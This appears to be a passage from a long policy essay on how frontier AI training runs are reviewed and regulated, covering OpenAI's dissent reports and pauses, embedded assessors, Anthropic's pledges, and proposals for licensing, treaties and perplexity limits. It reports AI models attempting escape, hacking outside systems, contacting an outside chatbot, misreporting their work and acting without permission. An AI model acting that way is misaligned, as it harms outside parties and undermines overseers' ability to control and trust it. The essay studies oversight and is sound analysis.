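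The dissent report may be the most useful step. Members of US animal research committees seem reluctant to be the first to raise an awkward topic, and at OpenAI someone would have the job of raising it. The report also gives the senior leaders a second source of information. If three leaders each have a 60% chance of spotting a serious flaw and judge independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one will spot it. That chance falls to 60% if they all rely on the same document and overlook the same things.

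Separate vetoes also block more safe runs. If each leader wrongly objects to 10% of safe runs, and they again judge independently, together they will block 27% of safe runs. Leaders who know this may become reluctant to use the veto.

One of the vetoes belongs to a research leader, who may also be in charge of the run. This conflict of interest is less serious than on a committee that votes by majority, since a research leader who wants the run cannot overrule the other two. But all three leaders work for a company that earns money from new models, much as the independent ethics boards for human trials are paid by the companies whose research they review. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, proposes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* giving the board and technical staff vetoes too, so that the power to stop a run isn't concentrated at one level of management.

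He also wants OpenAI to count an attempted escape as an incident even when the safeguards stop it. This would give reviewers more incidents to learn from, which is also why a pathogen laboratory should count torn gloves as well as infections.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, according to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They do not cover the use of a finished model inside the company or its release to customers.

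### What OpenAI requires and what it "may" do

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI had begun to put the guidelines into practice by the time it published them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains the company's current rules. A model goes through three stages: research (which includes training), use by OpenAI's employees, and release. The table separates the checks that OpenAI requires from those it describes more loosely. In the second row, "aligned" means the model behaves as its developers intend.

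| Check | Status |
|---|---|
| Safety review before a model moves to the next stage | Required |
| Stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training | Required |
| Approved safety justification for each research job in which a model acts as an agent | Required |
| Review of the company's decision with the Safety Advisory Group | "May" happen |
| Oversight by the board's Safety and Security Committee | "May" happen |
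| Dissent report, reply and separate vetoes | Proposed in September |

The safety review takes place when a model leaves a stage. Training belongs to the research stage, so this rule alone would not prevent a dangerous run from starting. The rule on safety justifications partly addresses this. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central system that numbers all research jobs and can block any of them. Any job in which a model acts as an agent, taking actions as well as answering questions, must have an approved justification.

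This lets OpenAI enforce its decisions in a way that animal committees can't. A committee that approves a mouse study usually has to trust the laboratory to follow the plan, whereas OpenAI can stop a job centrally. The system cannot check whether the approved justification was sound.

The word "may" matters because the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee are further from the training team than anyone else in the process. Optional review is reasonable for small experiments, since a board committee that had to read every justification would soon have no time to read any properly. But if OpenAI can choose when to consult these bodies, it can leave them out when a launch is late. It could prevent this by listing the kinds of run that must go to them, such as any run larger than the last one.

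### Paused runs and a shelved model

OpenAI has stopped training at least twice. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August 2026. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller ones to test its safeguards. Many other jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, says that staff could not proceed until their runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

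The next pause followed the incident of 20 September, in which the model contacted the outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. When training resumed on 1 October, the company had disconnected the models from the internet.

These pauses were expensive, which makes them better evidence than a written rule. OpenAI told Help Net Security that the new security standards had caused significant costs and delays to its research. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since complained that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, without its knowing whether other companies apply similar standards. The company uses this to argue for shared limits on what models can do.

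But both pauses came after something had gone wrong. They show that OpenAI will stop a run once it has evidence of a problem, but a prospective review should sometimes stop one before that. There seems to be no public example of a leader vetoing a run or of a dissent report changing one.

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* the new model had got worse in two ways. It was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

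OpenAI's cancellation of a flagship product is hard to dismiss as a formality, and it shows that review before release can work. It is little evidence about review before training, because OpenAI had already trained the model. The company hopes to use the same underlying model for more reinforcement learning. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Customers dislike a model that misreports its work, so OpenAI had both a commercial and a safety reason to hold it back. A better test would be a model that customers would like but that is dangerous to train.

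### Warnings from employees

The strongest evidence against OpenAI's internal review comes from the months before the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, *New York Times*, 2026) reports that two employees emailed executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say the company added no security measures.

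The employees are anonymous, but the reporters saw the messages, so the account does not depend only on what people remember after a disaster. It predates the September procedure, under which the same warning could appear in a dissent report and the training team would have to reply. This would leave a record, and a leader who ignored the warning would be accountable for the result. But a team in a hurry could still reply that the schedule left no time, and the leaders could accept that answer.

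David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, resigned and criticised OpenAI in *The Atlantic* in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, he wrote that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He objected to its habit of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appeared. OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The pauses and the GPT-6.1 Astra decision support the claim about slowing down, but the Hugging Face attack is evidence against the claim that OpenAI keeps its models' capabilities within what it can safely manage.

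OpenAI's critics and its management also disagree about the staff who assess the worst risks. In August the *Financial Times* reported that the company had split up its Preparedness team. OpenAI denied disbanding it and told TNW that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

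### Three disputed dismissals

News emerged on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had helped lead the programme that developed safety cases. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which Balesni also worked on.

OpenAI accuses Korbak, Wang and Balesni of passing on sensitive information without following the proper procedures, including to an outside group of reviewers, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. The three reply in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they never went beyond what their jobs required. They say the investigation was unprecedented and that the company was writing its policies as it went along. Wang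 adds that she opened a sensitive email by accident, because the IT department had not removed her access to an executive's inbox, and that she reported it within minutes.

OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said that an investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns", and that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for doing so.

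Outsiders cannot judge who is right, because OpenAI has not published its findings, but the dispute still affects the review process. Korbak and colleagues say employees no longer know when normal cooperation with outside experts becomes a breach of policy. The author of a dissent report has to criticise a project that senior colleagues want, and may need to consult someone outside the company to do it well. If employees think this could get them dismissed, they may write milder reports, even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. The company could reassure them by publishing clear rules on outside contact and reporting how often dissent reports lead to changes.

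### The embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with access to a company's internal models, records and staff. After Anthropic promised to admit evaluators with the same access as employees, Altman pledged on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. The table summarises the agreements' terms, as Mowshowitz describes them in a later issue of his newsletter.

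| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with access to selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Access to saved versions of the model, records of its attempts and monitoring records; METR sets its own priorities within that run |
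| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with access to selected models, test results and safety-case documents; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |

Apollo's assessment most resembles a check of a safety case, because it tests four claims that such a document might contain: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. If Apollo found evidence against one of these claims, OpenAI's leaders would have a reason to stop the next run. METR's work resembles a retrospective assessment, since it examines a run that OpenAI has already decided to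 do.

The assessors face limits on what they can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

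If an employee tells Apollo that a run began before its safety case was finished, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions. This rule protects the company from false rumours, and a careful auditor would want a second source anyway. But readers may never learn about a problem that the company did not record.

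Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but says they do not meet Altman's pledge. The assessments are short, the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four partners will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower.

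The three dismissed researchers also see the agreements as a retreat. Balesni recalls that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left, and that he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access.

OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and says they fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement that it and other AI companies signed in September. It says its rules have to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It and Transluce also plan a longer assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model. Starting with a pilot is sensible, since a company that gives outsiders full access on the first day could leak its models or its customers' data. But the first phase falls well short of what Altman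 promised. Slack is the clearest example, because a team might discuss there whether to delay a run, and an ordinary employee can use it.

### Anthropic's pledge and its delays

Anthropic first published its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023 and has changed its commitments more than once since. It originally promised to define each level of safety measures in detail before it reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released a model at the third level without having defined the fourth as originally promised. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced that promise, and that its policy did set general thresholds for the fourth level.

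A more important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this change is that a pause by one company does little good if a less careful rival overtakes it. One objection is that the policy removes the requirement to pause when a rival is close and companies are most tempted to cut corners.

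Even so, Anthropic later paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks in the summer of 2026, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An environment is the set of tasks and tools a model practises with. Pausing only the riskier ones let other training continue, much as an animal research committee might suspend one procedure without closing the laboratory.

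On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns mainly by predicting text. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that he wanted more time to make models behave more reliably and protect them from theft, and would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough. He described the delay as a precaution, not a response to any incident.

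If so, this is closer to prospective review than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic set a condition before the run began. Anthropic will also judge for itself whether it has met that condition. It has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and plans to add more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. It also postponed the general release of some advanced models and the full use of one inside the company.

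The delay may have hurt Anthropic less than it would have hurt a company that was behind. Mowshowitz wrote in September that the GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation left Anthropic in a strong position, which made it easier to hold back. On 9 November, three weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had released two upgraded models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a rival were ahead.

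Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that is more capable than earlier ones before using that model to help develop more powerful successors. Researchers can use the time to look for faults that the model might pass on, for example by writing flawed code for the next training run. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, and it is only useful if researchers can extend it when they find a fault or have not finished looking.

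### Whether a run is needed

Neither company appears to apply a necessity test to its training runs. A safety case is an argument about risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that the risk is not unacceptable. A run could meet that standard even if nobody needed the model. Amodei's reasons for Anthropic's delay also concerned safety and security.

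Suppose a company sets a limit of 1 in 500 for the chance that a run causes a serious attack on outsiders. It plans a large run with a risk of 1 in 1,000. A smaller run, in which the model cannot use a network, would give 90% of the improvement with a risk of 1 in 10,000. A review of safety alone would approve the large run because its risk is under the limit, but under a necessity test the company would have to explain why it needs the remaining 10% of the improvement.

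The total risk also depends on the number of runs. With 50 runs a year at a risk of 1 in 1,000 each, the chance of at least one attack is about 4.9%. If the company could use an existing model to learn everything that ten of those runs would show, skipping those ten would reduce the chance to about 3.9%, even with the risk per run unchanged.

OpenAI did use smaller runs in August before going ahead with its largest. This was good practice, but OpenAI ran them to find out whether the large run would be safe and did not suggest that they might replace it. Mowshowitz quotes Sean Heelan, who thinks OpenAI starts from the position that its reinforcement learning "must" occur and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan would reverse the order, allowing a company to train only once it could guarantee no interference with other people's systems.

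OpenAI has come closer to the question of need when discussing AI that improves itself without human direction. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* describes a blog post in which OpenAI wrote that nobody should pursue this until it is safe, and that the decision should also depend on "informed democratic choices" about the benefits and risks. This would make benefits part of the decision about a whole direction of research, but a reviewer could not use it to choose between two training runs.

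A company might object that the necessity test does not suit its work, because a mouse study has one question while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, many of which nobody can predict. Most industries also do not have to prove that a product is needed. A car maker must show that a new car is safe, but buyers decide whether they want it. The people at Hugging Face, however, had not bought anything or agreed to any risk. In that respect a training run is more like research on a dangerous virus, and the 2017 US rules for such research included a test of whether there was a safer way to answer the question.

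The companies' other argument is competition. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Business Today and other reporters that he felt great urgency to advance, partly to prepare for similar development elsewhere. If rivals will soon build an equally capable model, a company may need its own to learn how to defend against theirs. This could justify some runs, particularly those that produce defensive tools. But every company can make the same argument about the others, so a reviewer who accepted it without further evidence would never refuse a run. The training team could instead state what it expects to learn, who would use it, and why an existing model or a smaller run would not be enough. Whoever writes the dissent report could then challenge those claims along with the estimate of risk.

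## Proposals for outside approval of frontier AI training

A company that reviews its own training runs can ignore what its reviewers find. Some researchers therefore want a government to decide whether the largest runs may start. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked US lawmakers to give the government the power to stop a run. OpenAI's leaders would rather have companies agree on limits among themselves. The US government checks models after training, shortly before their release.

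### From notice to permission

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how a government could tighten its control of training in stages:

1. A company has to notify the government before it starts a frontier training run.
2. As models become more capable, the company also has to submit a risk assessment, possibly a safety case. It describes the abilities and dangers it expects, its security and its plans for testing. Outside assessors comment on this document or do the assessment themselves.
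3. Eventually, some runs need a regulator's approval, as rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments already do. If the regulator cannot be confident that the risk is low enough, the run does not go ahead.

These rules would apply only to training runs above a set amount of computing. Belfield uses a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer does. This is about five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it covers only a few runs. The amount of computing is a rough guide to danger, but a company knows it before the run starts, whereas it often learns what a model can do only afterwards.

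The regulator would also need a way to find undeclared training runs. Belfield suggests that auditors could receive reports on how heavily the largest data centres use their chips, and that inspectors might visit. A company that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips, which would be a serious penalty because only one to three companies in the world can do some of the steps in making them.

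### A treaty to limit the scale of training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes stopping frontier training altogether. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote it. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) until researchers know how to make it safe.

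Under the proposed treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times the upper limit, so frontier runs would be banned without review unless the coalition raised that limit. People could keep using existing models.

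Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The coalition would also restrict research on better training methods, because these let a company train a more capable model with the same amount of computing.

With a fixed limit, reviewers don't have to predict what each new model will do, but the limit also rules out runs that would have been safe and useful. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose some of AI's benefits, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections might leak secrets. They think the treaty is worth these drawbacks because many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. Somebody who put it at one in 100,000 might well reject the treaty even if the inspections worked perfectly. As with enhanced viruses, the decision depends on a probability that nobody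 can measure directly. Scher and colleagues also admit that governments do not yet have the political will to agree to the treaty.

### Review before release

Under Executive Order 14409, US officials get 30 days of access to a frontier model before its release. They can test what the finished model can do instead of guessing. But their review, like OpenAI's own reviews before release, comes too late to prevent harm during training.

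The government has kept secret its criteria for holding back AI models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that the public does not know which models it covers or who may read the framework. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports that the agencies involved have been sued and that critics accuse them of revealing very little about how they test models. Without the criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials held a model back for safety or for political reasons.

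The government has already shown it can take a model off the market. In June 2026 it put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had just released, and the company shut down access to both. According to Masnick (2026), the government acted after Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, alerted it to a way around the models' safeguards.

Other proposals from 2026, including those from the Washington policy groups Third Way and Americans for Responsible Innovation, also focus on release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The strength of the review would therefore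 depend on CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time.

Whether companies can release a model before its review is finished can matter as much as the quality of the finished reviews. If CAISI could fully test eight models a year and companies wanted to release twelve without waiting for approval, four would reach customers without a complete evaluation. If companies had to wait, every model would eventually be fully evaluated, but the queue would grow by four models a year.

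### Limits measured by perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree not to cross certain limits until they could better understand and monitor their models. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests defining the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

Language models predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To measure perplexity, researchers show the model new text and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They take the logarithm of each probability, average the results and drop the minus sign:

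log-perplexity = −(average of the logarithms of the probabilities)

A perfect prediction would score 0, so a lower score is better. The table shows some of Pachocki's published scores. The last column converts them into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
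|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Engineers can measure perplexity while a model is training. A company could therefore stop a run when perplexity reached the limit, without having predicted the model's abilities.

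Companies would have to reach a safety milestone to go further. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Business Standard noted that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect.

On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that there should be limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The second is that companies should pass each threshold only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

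Altman and Brockman do not say who would check these claims or what would happen to a company that broke a limit, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. They also do not give governments a specific role.

### Why companies' scores are hard to compare

Companies divide text into tokens differently, so equally good models can get different scores. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, and each model's log-probabilities add up to −200. One model divides the file into 250 tokens, so its log-perplexity is 0.80. The other divides it into 200 longer tokens, so its log-perplexity is 1.00. If the agreed limit were 0.85, only the first company would have crossed it.

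Dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens removes the difference, because both models then score 0.20. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, has suggested a measure of this kind. Microsoft has also published a score of 0.819 for one of its models, which is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft uses the same tokens and had permission to use the same test text.

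Other companies lack that permission. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI's test text is a snapshot of its own code. Outsiders therefore cannot check the scores. If OpenAI published the code, a rival could train a model on it and get a better score without having a better model. A neutral body could avoid both problems by keeping its own secret test text and running the test for everyone.

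A common test would still miss capabilities gained after pretraining. Pachocki accepts that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although the models are almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress OpenAI made in that time. This is a good reason to combine perplexity with other tests, as Pachocki proposes, but companies would have to agree on those tests too.

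### Amodei's proposals for a law

In June 2026 Amodei argued that the United States should regulate AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, and should be able to block or reverse a model's release. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) extends the idea to training.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the rules Anthropic's CEO has proposed. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it started training a new frontier model, and again before using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies, or outside testers they had approved, would test and audit the models. Officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable, or if a model reached a certain level of ability without matching safeguards. Companies would also have to accept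 embedded assessors, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

Amodei would let officials veto a training run, while the final stage of Belfield's proposal would require a company to get permission first. The difference matters most when officials are overworked, because a run nobody has examined goes ahead under a veto but waits under a permission system.

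Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies could use for research. According to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026), he prefers limits linked to abilities because they give companies a direct reason to improve their safeguards. A cap on computing would give companies the same allowance regardless of how careful they were.

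*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Amodei as writing that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the law. Official approval would therefore not protect a company from lawsuits, which would give it a reason to keep looking for dangers after its training run had passed review.

The table compares who would decide, when, on what evidence and with what power.

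| Proposal | Who decides | When | Evidence | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield, final stage | Government regulator | Before the run | Expected abilities and risks, security, test plans | The run needs approval |
| Scher and colleagues | Coalition led by the United States and China | Before the run | Amount of computing, with checks on chips | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval needed from 10²² to 10²⁴ |
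| Executive Order 14409 | US government | 30 days before release | Access to the finished model | Unclear, because the criteria are secret |
| Framework examined by the Institute for Security and Technology | The company, after CAISI's evaluation | Before release | CAISI's tests | None |
| Pachocki, Altman and Brockman | Companies, by agreement | At each threshold | Perplexity, other tests, safeguards | No enforcer or penalty |
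| Amodei | Government | From the start of training | Risk assessments, tests, audits | Officials can block training, internal use or release |

Congress has not adopted Amodei's plan. Business Standard reports that Democrats' gains in the midterm elections could lead to new efforts to regulate AI, but President Trump opposes broad restrictions.

### Secrecy and scarce expertise

Companies treat their training plans as trade secrets, and an office holding the plans of several rivals would attract spies. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describes Amodei's proposal to share sensitive material with evaluators or regulators without necessarily publishing it. This is reasonable for a company's methods, but it does not justify secret criteria. Officials can publish the standard a model must meet without revealing how any company trained its model. They may have to withhold individual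 test questions, since companies could train their models on them.

Outside reviewers also need to understand methods that few people outside the companies use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) favour rigorous third-party assessment. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that it is wise to build a new industry of private assessors when there are only about five frontier companies. It thinks a government team could be faster and more independent.

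The small number of runs makes the shortage of experts easier to manage. Belfield expects each company to start a frontier run only once or twice a year. Five companies with two runs each would produce ten reviews a year, so a team of 20 experts could spend two person-years on each. By comparison, British animal research inspectors have less than a day for each version of an application.

That estimate works for pretraining but not for reinforcement learning, where a company may start many jobs and change the tasks as it goes. A regulator would probably have to approve a whole programme of training, with conditions, much as a British project licence covers up to five years of animal experiments. The regulator would know less about each run under a broader approval.

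A company's report can also mislead good experts. Mowshowitz worries that a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law but tells the reader little. He cites Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with California's AI law, SB 53, alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The existence of two documents is a reason for a reviewer to ask for the records a company uses in its own decisions, as well as the report written for the regulator, though it does not prove that either document is misleading.

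### Capture

A regulator may end up serving the companies it regulates. A Hot Air opinion article hostile to Amodei argues that organisations linked to Anthropic, its investors and its founders would become the auditors of the whole industry. The article does not show that any assessor has misjudged a model, but the field is so small that an assessor may well have worked for one of the companies or taken its money.

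The six signatories of the voluntary White House Accord have agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of December 2026, according to a White House statement in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). A company that hires its own auditor can replace it, so the auditor has the same reason to be lenient as a commercial ethics board for drug trials.

Amodei's plan partly addresses this by requiring a government licence for outside testers. A law could go further and let the regulator assign testers to companies and pay the testers from a fee on the whole industry. It could also ban testers from owning shares in the companies. None of this would prevent the government from abusing its power, for example by delaying a company that had criticised the president. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make that harder.

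Another fear is that large companies want rules that keep smaller rivals out. A high computing threshold reduces this risk, because start-ups that cannot afford a frontier run would not need permission to train smaller models. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would affect many more developers, because it would require approval starting at 10²² FLOP, one ten-thousandth of Belfield's threshold.

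### OpenAI's opposition to licensing

OpenAI says it opposes licensing, and its November proposals rely on agreement between companies instead. Companies could reach an agreement faster than Congress could pass a law, and could revise the agreement more easily as tests improved. Altman and Brockman also want standards that allow for different technical approaches, which a licensing office might find hard to judge.

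But OpenAI's complaint that it cannot tell whether its rivals are equally careful is an argument for outside checks. Under an agreement without inspections, each company would still have to trust its rivals' reports, and the first to break the agreement would gain the most. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's similar argument that the public is at risk if even one company abandons its voluntary commitments.

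Inspections do not require a licence for every training run. An independent body could measure perplexity and publish the results, and companies could suspend the agreement if one of them cheated. This would address OpenAI's complaint about its rivals but would not protect the public if all the companies agreed on limits that were too weak.

### Delay and foreign competitors

Belfield thinks a risk assessment would add little work, because companies already plan frontier runs carefully and training takes months. A regulator could read the assessment while the company was preparing its data and chips. However, a company could not always answer the regulator's questions quickly, and building a new safeguard might take longer than the review.

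President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to close the gap. By that estimate, a single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a third to a half of the US lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because Amodei's waiting period restricts only the use of a new model to improve its successors. The company could still sell the model and use it for safety research.

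Amodei would protect the lead by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, as well as remote access from China to data centres. Belfield would spread the rules by letting countries import advanced chips only if an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), had certified their rules on frontier training. The arrangement would resemble the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

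Both plans depend on control of the chip supply, so they would weaken if China could make enough advanced chips itself, or if better methods let a company train a frontier model with far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues want China to help run their treaty from the start, which would address the problem directly but is much harder to achieve.

### Predicting what a model will do

A reviewer can use computing power and perplexity to estimate roughly how capable a model will be, but not to predict which new abilities it will have. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and that he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. A regulator reading the company's plan is unlikely to predict this any better than he can.

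The regulator could approve a run in stages by testing the copies of the model that a company saves during training. For example, it might test the copy saved when log-perplexity reached 0.75, and then decide whether the run could continue to 0.72. This would replace one long-range forecast with several shorter ones. The tests would have to include some further training of the saved copy, because a model straight from pretraining may not show what it could do after reinforcement learning. This extra training would make each stage slower and more expensive.

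Staged approval would also leave some risk before the first test, so the regulator would still need to check containment before the run began. It could do that without knowing exactly what the model would learn.

### Whether anyone asks if the run is needed

None of the training proposals would require a developer to show that a run is needed. Belfield and Amodei would have officials judge the risk, and Altman and Brockman would have companies demonstrate safeguards. Scher and colleagues would ban the largest runs however useful they might be. Altman and Brockman come closest to the question of need when they write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. But even if society approved that aim, a particular run could be an unnecessarily dangerous way to reach it.

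Suppose a company wants to train a new frontier model to find security flaws in hospital software before criminals do. The aim is worthwhile. Under a necessity test, the company would also have to show how well it could reach the aim by other means. It might give the reviewer these invented estimates for a set of programs with 1,000 flaws:

| Method | Flaws found | Chance of a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
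| Existing model with better tools | 550 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Existing model with extra training on security, and no network access | 750 | 1 in 5,000 |
| New frontier model | 850 | 1 in 500 |

If the hospitals need only 700 of the flaws found, the new run fails the necessity test, because extra training of the existing model would be enough. If they need 800, the run passes, provided no other safer method would work. The company therefore has to state its target before it presents the options, because otherwise it could choose a target that only the new model can reach.

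Often there is no clear target, and every extra flaw found is worth something. The reviewer then has to compare the extra benefit with the extra risk. The new model would find 100 more flaws than the specially trained one, but the chance of an incident would be 0.18 percentage points higher. It would be worth training only if an incident did less harm than leaving about 56,000 flaws unfixed (100 ÷ 0.0018).

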